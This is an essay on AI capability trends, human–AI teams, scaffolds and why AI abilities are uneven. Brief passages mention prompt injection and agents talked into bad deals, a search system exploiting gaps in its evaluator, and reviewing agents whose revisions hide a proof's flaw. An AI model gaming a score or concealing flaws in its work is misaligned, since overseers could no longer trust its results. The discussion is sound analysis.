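The case that the gap is closing fast rests on the trend. The 50% horizon went from one hour to at least 16 in little more than a year, and then to about a working week if the reports on METR's new tests are right. A 40-hour horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 400 hours, or ten working weeks, within a year. OpenAI's figures, which come from real work, also improved quickly.

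AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this estimate is based on scores on well-specified tests, the kind agents already do best on. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

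Naam argues the opposite, that tests overstate what agents can do. Test designers need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of what makes real work difficult. The human times may also be too long, because METR's testers were skilled but new to the task, and someone who knew the project well might be up to ten times as fast. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's tests would give tasks 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

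Both sides can find support in OpenAI's four success rates. Fitting METR's type of curve to them, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Each column is based on only two success rates, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks much shorter than those in either group. But the pattern makes sense if agents have become far better at long tasks that suit them and still fail at some short ones for reasons largely unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or a need for judgement. Such agents would be increasingly useful to people who can check their work, but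 still hard to leave unsupervised.

Naam's comparison is also weak because nobody has measured how often OpenAI's researchers would succeed at the same tasks. A capable new employee might need correcting on more than one assignment in five as well. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

### Which people do the agents fall short of?

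Nearly all these tests compare agents with professionals, but most adults would fail almost every task in METR's tests, however long they had. On long software projects with clear goals and good automatic checks, the best agents very probably outperform the typical person already, and may be close to many professionals. The common claim that AI can't carry out long projects is out of date for this kind of work.

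The typical person's advantage is that they can hold down a job. Millions of people with no special talent run shops, look after clients and manage offices for years. They learn what their employer wants and usually know when to ask for help. Nobody has measured the difference directly by giving ordinary adults and the agents of late 2026 the same job for six months. The failures at Anthropic's shop involved older models, and the agents that failed in research and at Epoch were held to a professional standard. Together, though, these failures make it unlikely that current agents could match an ordinary employee over months without supervision. Agents that couldn't do this would fall short of AGI, because so much human work requires it.

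## Can people and software make up for what the AI lacks?

An AI agent that can't manage a long project alone may still do most of the work if a person or, to some extent, a scaffold supplies the goals, memory and judgement. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a division of labour. If the combination works well enough, a human–AI team could do superhuman work before AGI exists. Chess players were teaming up with computers long before language models existed.

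### Human–AI teams in chess

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, in which both players consult a computer during the game. According to Internet Chess Club (2025), the idea was that a human guiding a computer would be stronger than either alone. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes the first match, a six-game 3–3 draw between Kasparov and Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers, so using them seems to have removed much of his advantage, probably because they caught both players' tactical mistakes.

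Freestyle chess tournaments allowed any mix of people and programs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters in one such tournament in June 2005. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 would expect to score about one point in 200 games against a grandmaster rated 2600. The amateurs were evidently much better at working with their computers than the grandmasters were. By Kasparov's account, human–computer teams at the tournament also dominated the strongest programs playing alone.

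According to *The Rise and Fall*, a short history of the format, the human partners made programs search particular lines more deeply and guided them through endgames that early programs misplayed. Both contributions correct weaknesses in the program, so they become less useful as programs improve.

Human partners were still useful to chess programs eight years after Deep Blue's victory, but it is hard to say when they stopped being useful. A proper test would compare the same program on the same hardware with and without a human partner over many games, which tournaments didn't do. Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists the Rajlich team as a winner in June 2006, but Vasik Rajlich had written Rybka, the strongest program of the time, so his team's win is weak evidence for the value of human advice. Top-level correspondence players are allowed to use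 programs, but nearly all their games now end in draws, which would hide any small human contribution. The rough estimate that programs no longer needed human partners by about 2016 is plausible but unproven.

### Why do teams often do worse than the AI alone?

Freestyle players were enthusiasts who knew their programs well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on more ordinary teams, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

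*When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) reports that in a test of spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. For every 100 reviews, the people must have changed four more of the AI's correct verdicts than its wrong ones. Someone who does little better than chance is unlikely to know when the AI is wrong. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and the team scored 90%. Those people knew enough to use the AI's good suggestions and ignore the bad ones.

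More generally, teams of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better at the task and lose when the AI was. They also did worse on decisions than on creating things such as text, though far fewer experiments covered creative work. One likely reason is that people and AI can divide creative work, whereas in a decision both usually answer the same question and the person picks an answer.

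Most of these experiments used AI that is now very old. But the same problem appeared in the more recent medical experiment with GPT-4o and similar chatbots, where people using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone. If AI overtakes people at more tasks, asking a person to make the final decision will more often worsen the result. People will still be useful for the parts of a job they do better than the AI.

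### AlphaEvolve

Scaffolds can take over some of what a human partner does. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that keeps improving a computer program. It works like this:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any solution a score.
2. The scaffold picks an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and gives them to a language model along with their scores.
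3. The model suggests a change to the code.
4. The scaffold runs the new program and the evaluator scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the process repeats from step 2.

The database stores what the model has already tried, so the model doesn't have to remember it. The model doesn't have to judge its own work either, and most of its suggestions can be useless as long as a few raise the score. The database also keeps a variety of programs, since one that scores slightly worse today may lead to a better one later.

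AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems about finding the best possible object of some kind. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

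People still did an important part of the work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. The need for an evaluator rules out problems where testing an idea takes a laboratory experiment, and writing an evaluator is difficult even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A program that searches for high scores will exploit any gap between what the evaluator measures and what its author wanted.

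### The AI co-mathematician

Much research has no evaluator, because nobody can write code that scores a half-finished idea. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) presents a scaffold for this kind of work that runs on ordinary Gemini models. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with a mathematician until they agree on a research question and goals. It then starts parallel lines of work, each led by an agent that can assign other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof.

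Fixed rules stop the agents from declaring success too early. A coding agent can't mark its work as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts them, and every reviewer has to approve a report before it is final. If the agents get stuck, the coordinator asks the mathematician for help.

Epoch AI tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of FrontierMath without any human help. It solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly uses. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, because the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on how much text it could produce, while Epoch's usual test limits the text. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high on a corrected version of the problems, so even a large gain from a better scaffold may last only until a better model arrives.

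The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system to answer an open question in group theory. The question was whether every finite group has a finite description that would give an infinite group if any one of its rules were removed. Some agents looked for a proof and others for a counterexample. The system first produced a proof that a reviewing agent rejected as flawed. Lackenby read it anyway, thought its strategy was extremely clever and new to him, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. He thinks the system works best for people who know the area.

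The reviewing agents have other weaknesses. If an agent can't repair a flawed proof, repeated revisions sometimes hide the flaw from the reviewers. At other times the agents never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round. Zheng and colleagues say that current models are far behind people at judging what to do when a project runs into unexpected difficulties. They also point out that the system can write a 20-page proof attempt in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it.

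### How far can a scaffold move a score?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for one model in two scaffolds (ARC Prize calls them harnesses). The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises long conversations instead of losing them. The scores below are from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

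| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize published both sets of results on the same day. Astra scored much higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, with the 99.9% run at about $19,000 and the 62.7% run at about $26,000.

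Tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show why the scaffold matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the model also started to lose its record of the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the conversation raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

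Other scaffolds may have a similar effect. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% on the leaderboard. The company was testing its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation.

A change of scaffold can easily look like progress in the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement.

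### Does the scaffold's contribution count?

There is a good case for counting the Provider Adapter's 99.9% as Astra's own score. The adapter contains no hints about the games, and nobody tests people by erasing their thoughts after every move. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which gives a model all the information it needs and leaves it to choose what to write down. This isn't an unreasonable demand, since a person with a poor memory can often manage by taking good notes.

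A scaffold can reasonably be counted as part of the AI if the system works on a new task without anyone rewriting the scaffold. The Provider Adapter passes this practical test because OpenAI uses the same two features in its ordinary products. AlphaEvolve passes only partly, because its loop is general but someone has to write a new evaluator for every problem. Its results should therefore be credited to a human–AI team.

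Models can also build some of their own scaffolding. In a third harness, which let Astra write and run code, it made new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. These tools were Astra's own work, but ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no such tools, so the results aren't comparable with theirs.

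Even 99.9% doesn't make Astra superhuman in the strict sense. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed each level. The testers were about 500 members of the public, not the world's best players. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI either, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

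### Amdahl's law

A team can include a superhuman AI and still work at close to human speed. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up. The same arithmetic applies to a project in which AI does part of the work. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

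1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI now does 90% of the work 100 times as fast. That work shrinks from 90 days to 0.9, but the human part still takes ten days. The whole project takes 10.9 days, so it is only about nine times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
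| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

If people still did 10% of the work, making the AI ten times faster again would raise the speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. Halving the human part instead would raise it to about 17. AI can also create new work for people. If someone had to spend an extra five days checking the results, the 100-day project would take nearly 16 days and the speed-up would fall to about six.

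The formula assumes that people and AI take turns. If they can work at the same time, the delay may be shorter, but the project still can't finish before the people do.

### What happens in software companies?

Software is a good place to test this, because AI is very good at writing code and companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

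By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier figure of 21.2. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. He et al.'s main estimate of the effect of AI itself is lower, at 1.46 times, because it excludes changes that affected every developer in the same month. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

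Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much human work remained. If AI's part took no time, a speed-up of 2.09 means that the human part of a pull request took about 48% as long as the whole job used to, and a speed-up of 1.46 means that it took about 68% as long. People can therefore still do much of the work when AI writes nearly all the code.

Much of the remaining work was review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company partly avoided Amdahl's limit by giving some of the human work to machines.

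Reviewing less didn't cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers later undid about the same share of changes as before. But that measure would miss many hidden faults and any code that will be hard to maintain, so it may be too early to tell what the company lost.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and manage code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. This is their estimate of how much each kind of output grew with all the tools combined:

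| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink at almost every step from typing code to releasing a product. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work independently, because they can't release software directly. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since AI may write more of them than a job needs.

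Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. Any value below 1 means that unlimited amounts of one input can't make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with equal weights, which are invented here for illustration, output depends on code *X* and later human effort *H* as follows:

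output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, output is 1. If *X* then grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and output rises to only 1.26. By comparison, a project would go twice as fast under Amdahl's law if AI did half of it instantly. The full model links several stages like this one, so limited human effort can slow the work at each stage.

Customers can also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps were appearing in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't increased. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. A more capable AI could make better apps, but it probably couldn't help people find them sooner.

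### When is a team superhuman before AGI?

A team can already do superhuman work when a person chooses a goal that will stay fixed for a long time and software can check the results. The Bun port and Alpöge's proof are both examples. Sumner had a test suite to check the port and Alpöge had Lean to check the proof, so neither had to read everything the model wrote. AI can therefore help produce superhuman results with large consequences while it is still worse than the typical person at running a project.

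The person has to supply something the AI lacks, as Lackenby did when he saw the value of a failed proof. Doing so is becoming harder as models improve, and the fake-review experiment suggests that a partner with nothing to add may do harm. A team also can't grow just by running more copies of the model. If an expert has to judge every result, ten times as many results will need ten times as many experts or less careful checking.

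This makes superhuman teams much less likely in work such as managing a business, where goals change and nobody can write a test for a good decision. A shopkeeper who approved every price and discount would keep Claude from selling at a loss, but the shop would make decisions no faster than the shopkeeper could approve them, so the human share of the work in Amdahl's law would stay large.

Modest gains today are weak evidence about what will happen if humans do only a small share of the work. In the table above, raising AI's share from 50% to 90% multiplies the project's speed by about 4.6. Raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by about another 5.5, although this removes less than a quarter as much human work. A company could therefore see disappointing results for years and then speed up sharply once AI can do most of the remaining checks and decisions.

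## Why are AI abilities uneven, and will they even out?

How soon AI can take over the remaining human work depends on whether its weak abilities catch up with its strong ones. In an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gave four reasons why they might not. Some results are hard to check, some context is hard to give to a model, some settings contain people who want the model to fail, and some work is physical. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) adds a fifth reason, that some skills leave little training data.

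### Results that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. If the problem is a calculation with a known answer or a program with tests, a computer can easily score millions of attempts. Toner contrasts this with planning a child's summer around camps of different lengths, some of which the child's friends will attend. Most parents can do this, but it is hard to write a program that scores the plan. Business strategy is even harder to score, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

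Progress since the talk mostly fits this explanation. In 14 months, models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving almost all of them. But when models designed AI tests in November 2026, METR's staff found none of them useful. However, an ability can improve without an answer key. Researchers made chatbots more persuasive by training a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. That works because people can report their opinion after a ten-minute chat, while judging a business strategy takes much longer.

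### Skills that leave few written traces

Language models learn first from text, so the skills they learn best are the ones recorded in text. Mineault and colleagues argue that writing mostly records the results of thinking and leaves out much of the process, such as noticing that a plan is failing or recognising the limits of one's ability. They call these abilities "cognitive dark matter" because they affect behaviour but are hard to infer from it.

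For example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a chess app with three positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but they often chose illegal positions. When the researchers gave Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept using the same failing approach, although the program already included a chess library that could have checked the positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least check that the puzzles worked. The researchers accept that newer models may pass this test, and one example is weak evidence for a general cause.

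A lack of human examples also matters less when a computer can check the results. AlphaZero, for example, learned only from games against itself. The hardest abilities to train should therefore be those with few human examples and no quick way to check the results. One such ability is deciding which research question deserves a year's work, and agents did badly at that kind of judgement in several of the 2026 trials.

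### Unwritten context and hostile people

One of Toner's colleagues, who manages research finances at Georgetown, has to use several awkward websites, know which guidance is out of date and stay on good terms with the people who can approve exceptions. A software project is much easier for a model because nearly everything about it is already text.

Agents have become much better at finding written context. Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a keyboard that had no public instructions by reading the code of its apps. This skill doesn't help when only a colleague knows the information. An agent could ask, but it would have to know whom to ask, and the colleague would have to be willing to answer. This weakness could shrink without any improvement in the models if employers wrote more down.

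Attackers cause a different problem because they look for a model's worst case and can use it repeatedly, while ordinary tests measure how well the model does on average. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that an agent will read. This is a much smaller risk for a scientist using AI on her own data than for a bank or an army.

KataGo's developers trained it against one known trick, and researchers still found new ways to beat it. Employees could still talk Anthropic's shopkeeping agents into bad deals in December 2025. Neither case involved models from late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now. People fall for scams too, so a fair comparison would expose human employees to the same attackers.

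### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers need relatively little computation for reasoning that people find hard, but a great deal for perception and movement, which people find easy. This is known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that our ancestors needed to see and move to survive but didn't need skills like chess, so human brains see and move so well that we mistake these tasks for simple ones.

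Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, points out that AI has also made steady progress at recognising faces, using language and understanding other people, all of which our ancestors needed. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) lists social cognition among the strongest abilities of the systems it covers. How long ago an ability evolved is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be difficult for AI.

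The supply of data may be a better guide to where AI is strong. The internet contains billions of pictures and conversations but hardly any records of what a hand feels while tightening a bolt. In a classification adapted from earlier work, Mineault and colleagues list vision and language among AI's strongest abilities, and touch among those that researchers have rarely explored.

AGI, as defined here, requires only cognitive abilities, so an AI could qualify even if robots were still clumsy. But physical experience can matter for cognitive work. Toner's husband is a chemist whose experiments involve building parts, finding that they don't quite work and building different ones. Advising him is a cognitive task, since an experienced colleague could do it by video call, but that colleague would draw on decades of handling equipment. Robots can already run some simpler laboratories, where the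 work is mixing powders or liquids and measuring the result.

### How to measure unevenness

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index, which measures how far apart a model's abilities are. The first step is to convert the model's score on each task into human standard deviations above or below the human average:

zᵢ = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Any value above 3 then counts as 3, and any value below −3 counts as −3. This clipping stops one extreme result from dominating the index. If z̄ is the average of the clipped values over *N* tasks, the index is their standard deviation:

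J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N )

A perfectly even model scores zero, whether it is better or worse than people. The paper compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in school mathematics and on the ARC-AGI puzzles with those of its successor:

| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

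With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores. It fell because the newer model improved more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and it is poor evidence that Gemini's abilities are evening out. The two tasks use different human baselines, and measuring mathematics against ordinary adults instead of experts would make both models look more jagged. The mathematics competition also has only 15 questions, so a perfect result would score only 2.50. Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2 correct answers, so its mathematics score had much less room to rise than its puzzle score.

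Clipping can even reverse the trend. In the invented example used earlier to explain Grace's argument, AI reaches AGI in year 6, when the last of five abilities reaches the human median. This is how the index changes over those six years:

| | Now | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| With clipping at 3 | 2.33 | 1.17 |
| Without clipping | 2.87 | 4.83 |

The abilities seem to even out when scores are clipped, but the unclipped scores move further apart because mathematics reaches +13 while learning on the job only reaches zero. "Evening out" can therefore mean that the weakest abilities reach human level or that the gaps between abilities shrink, and one can happen without the other. AGI requires only the first.

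The size of a gap between abilities also depends on the scale used to measure them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores four. It is easier to establish whether a model's weakest abilities have reached human level, because that only requires knowing whether the model or the typical person did better.

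### A profile with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means the system matches a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
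| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled, but the abilities didn't even out. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 points to 3.1, because some scores reached the maximum while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. The scale stops at 10, so it can't show any superhuman ability. Both models scored low on speed despite getting full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, because the other seven speed tests cover things like reaction times and moving a pointer.

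The memory tests measure whether a model can recall yesterday's conversation or keep following a formatting rule it learned last week. Developers partly compensate for weak memory by giving models very long texts to work from. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses a strong ability to hide a weak one. They think it will fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They also warn that a system could score 90 overall despite a zero for storing memories, and still be badly impaired.

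GPT-5 is now an old model. The workplace study that listed social cognition as a strength is from August 2026 and covers newer systems, including two Gemini 3 models, but it uses a different list of eight abilities. Factual knowledge and language were also among the strongest, while planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight were among the weakest. The study's scores aren't comparable with those in the table, so they can't show how much memory has improved.

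### Do the abilities share a common cause?

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor, a single underlying score that helps predict a model's results on every test. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. A similar factor in people accounts for 40–50%.

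Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half of the variation in benchmark scores to one general dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten tests, and warns that many of the tests measure much the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports 90% for 19 models on five tests.

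These figures probably overstate how closely the abilities are connected. The samples include models released years apart, which Epoch AI notes differ on almost any task. Because the newer models are better at nearly everything, even unrelated abilities are correlated. Developers also train on much of the same text and try to improve on the same well-known tests. On a set of four tests, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* finds that the general factor's share fell from 92% in 2023–24 to 64% once reasoning models arrived, though the later figure comes from only four models.

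Even a very strong general factor is compatible with a very uneven profile. Suppose that three models have these invented scores, in human standard deviations:

| Model | Knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −3 |
| B | +3 | −2 |
| C | +4 | −1 |

Suppose knowledge and planning scores are perfectly correlated across a set of models, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, but every model is five standard deviations better at knowledge than at planning. Adding five standard deviations to every planning score would remove the gap without changing the correlation. The correlation measures how the models differ from each other, so it can't show how they compare with people. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* found a similar pattern in real systems, whose profiles had similar shapes but different overall levels.

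The cause of the correlation matters more for predicting whether abilities will even out. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world from a "contingent" one. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. The scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

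Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker dimension, which it called "Claudiness". Claude models were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on programming. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, since Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed it with special training or it disappeared as the models improved overall.

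### The case for evening out

Learning on the job could remove many weaknesses at once. A system that kept what it learned could pick up an employer's unwritten rules by working there, as people do, without anyone collecting training data in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could work by continually adjusting the model's network in response to experience. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last but accept that it may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AGI might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

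AI could also fix its weaknesses by doing AI research. Toner describes, without endorsing, the argument that once AI can automate this research, it can work on everything it is still bad at. AI already does a growing share of the research. Weaknesses can also shrink quickly from one model to the next, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

But automated researchers would face the same obstacles as human ones. They could write a test for a programming weakness in minutes, but they would still have to wait to find out whether a business plan had worked. Simulated businesses might speed this up, if they were realistic enough for the lessons to apply to real ones. Automated research is therefore likely to fix easily tested weaknesses first, which could widen the gaps between AI abilities for a while.

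### The case for persistence

Toner thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will matter a lot. She compares the transition to mixing hot and cold fluid, where the temperature will even out in the end but hot and cold patches can last for a long time. Some abilities may also be easy to multiply 100,000 times while others are still hard to use at all.

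As tasks get longer, people's success falls off much more gradually than AI models' does, and this difference has lasted through several generations of models. Mineault and colleagues compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with the length they complete 50% of the time. The 80% length has stayed at about a fifth of the 50% length since GPT-4, although both have grown enormously. For people, it is about a twenty-fifth, though this is a rough estimate. They think the difference arises because people notice and recover from their mistakes. The steady ratio for models suggests that they have become more reliable at each step without becoming much better at recovering.

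*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that we should expect any intelligence to have uneven abilities. A system with limited computing power can do better at one task if it doesn't also have to learn many unrelated ones. Training on several tasks can help when they have something in common, but it can hurt when they compete for capacity in the same network. The paper therefore favors separate AI systems for tasks as different as protein folding and laundry. One of its co-authors, Yann LeCun, is among the best-known critics of the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI.

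Goldfeder and colleagues think people are specialised too. They argue that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that human brains are extremely general, since they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. Both sides have a point, but the dispute makes little difference to when AGI arrives, because AGI has to match the typical person at the tasks people do, however narrow those tasks may be compared with all possible ones.

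Limited resources are a good reason to expect unequal abilities, but a weaker reason to expect some of them to stay below human level. A large enough system could be worse than the specialists in every field and still be better than the typical person in every field. It could also contain specialists of its own. Some current models already send each query to different parts of their network, and users still experience them as one general system.

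Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to surpass people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. The measure of success would be how fast it learns, rather than whether it has already mastered every human task. An SAI might fall short of AGI because it hadn't yet learned accounting, for example, but the gap would hardly matter if it could learn accounting in an afternoon. Goldfeder and colleagues argue against generality, but their proposal is close to the idea that learning on the job will even abilities out.

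The weakest abilities will probably keep improving, because companies have strong reasons to fix them and none of the five causes looks permanent. The gaps may still grow for years, because more computing power directly speeds up practice at mathematics and programming but doesn't make customers decide sooner whether they like a product.

### What data would decide?

Researchers could test several generations of models and a large, representative group of adults on the same tasks. These would have to include remembering things for weeks and dealing with people who are trying to cheat. Reporting the lowest and highest abilities separately, without capping any scores, would show whether the weakest abilities were reaching human level and whether the gaps were shrinking. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) says systematic work on describing jaggedness is still at an early stage.

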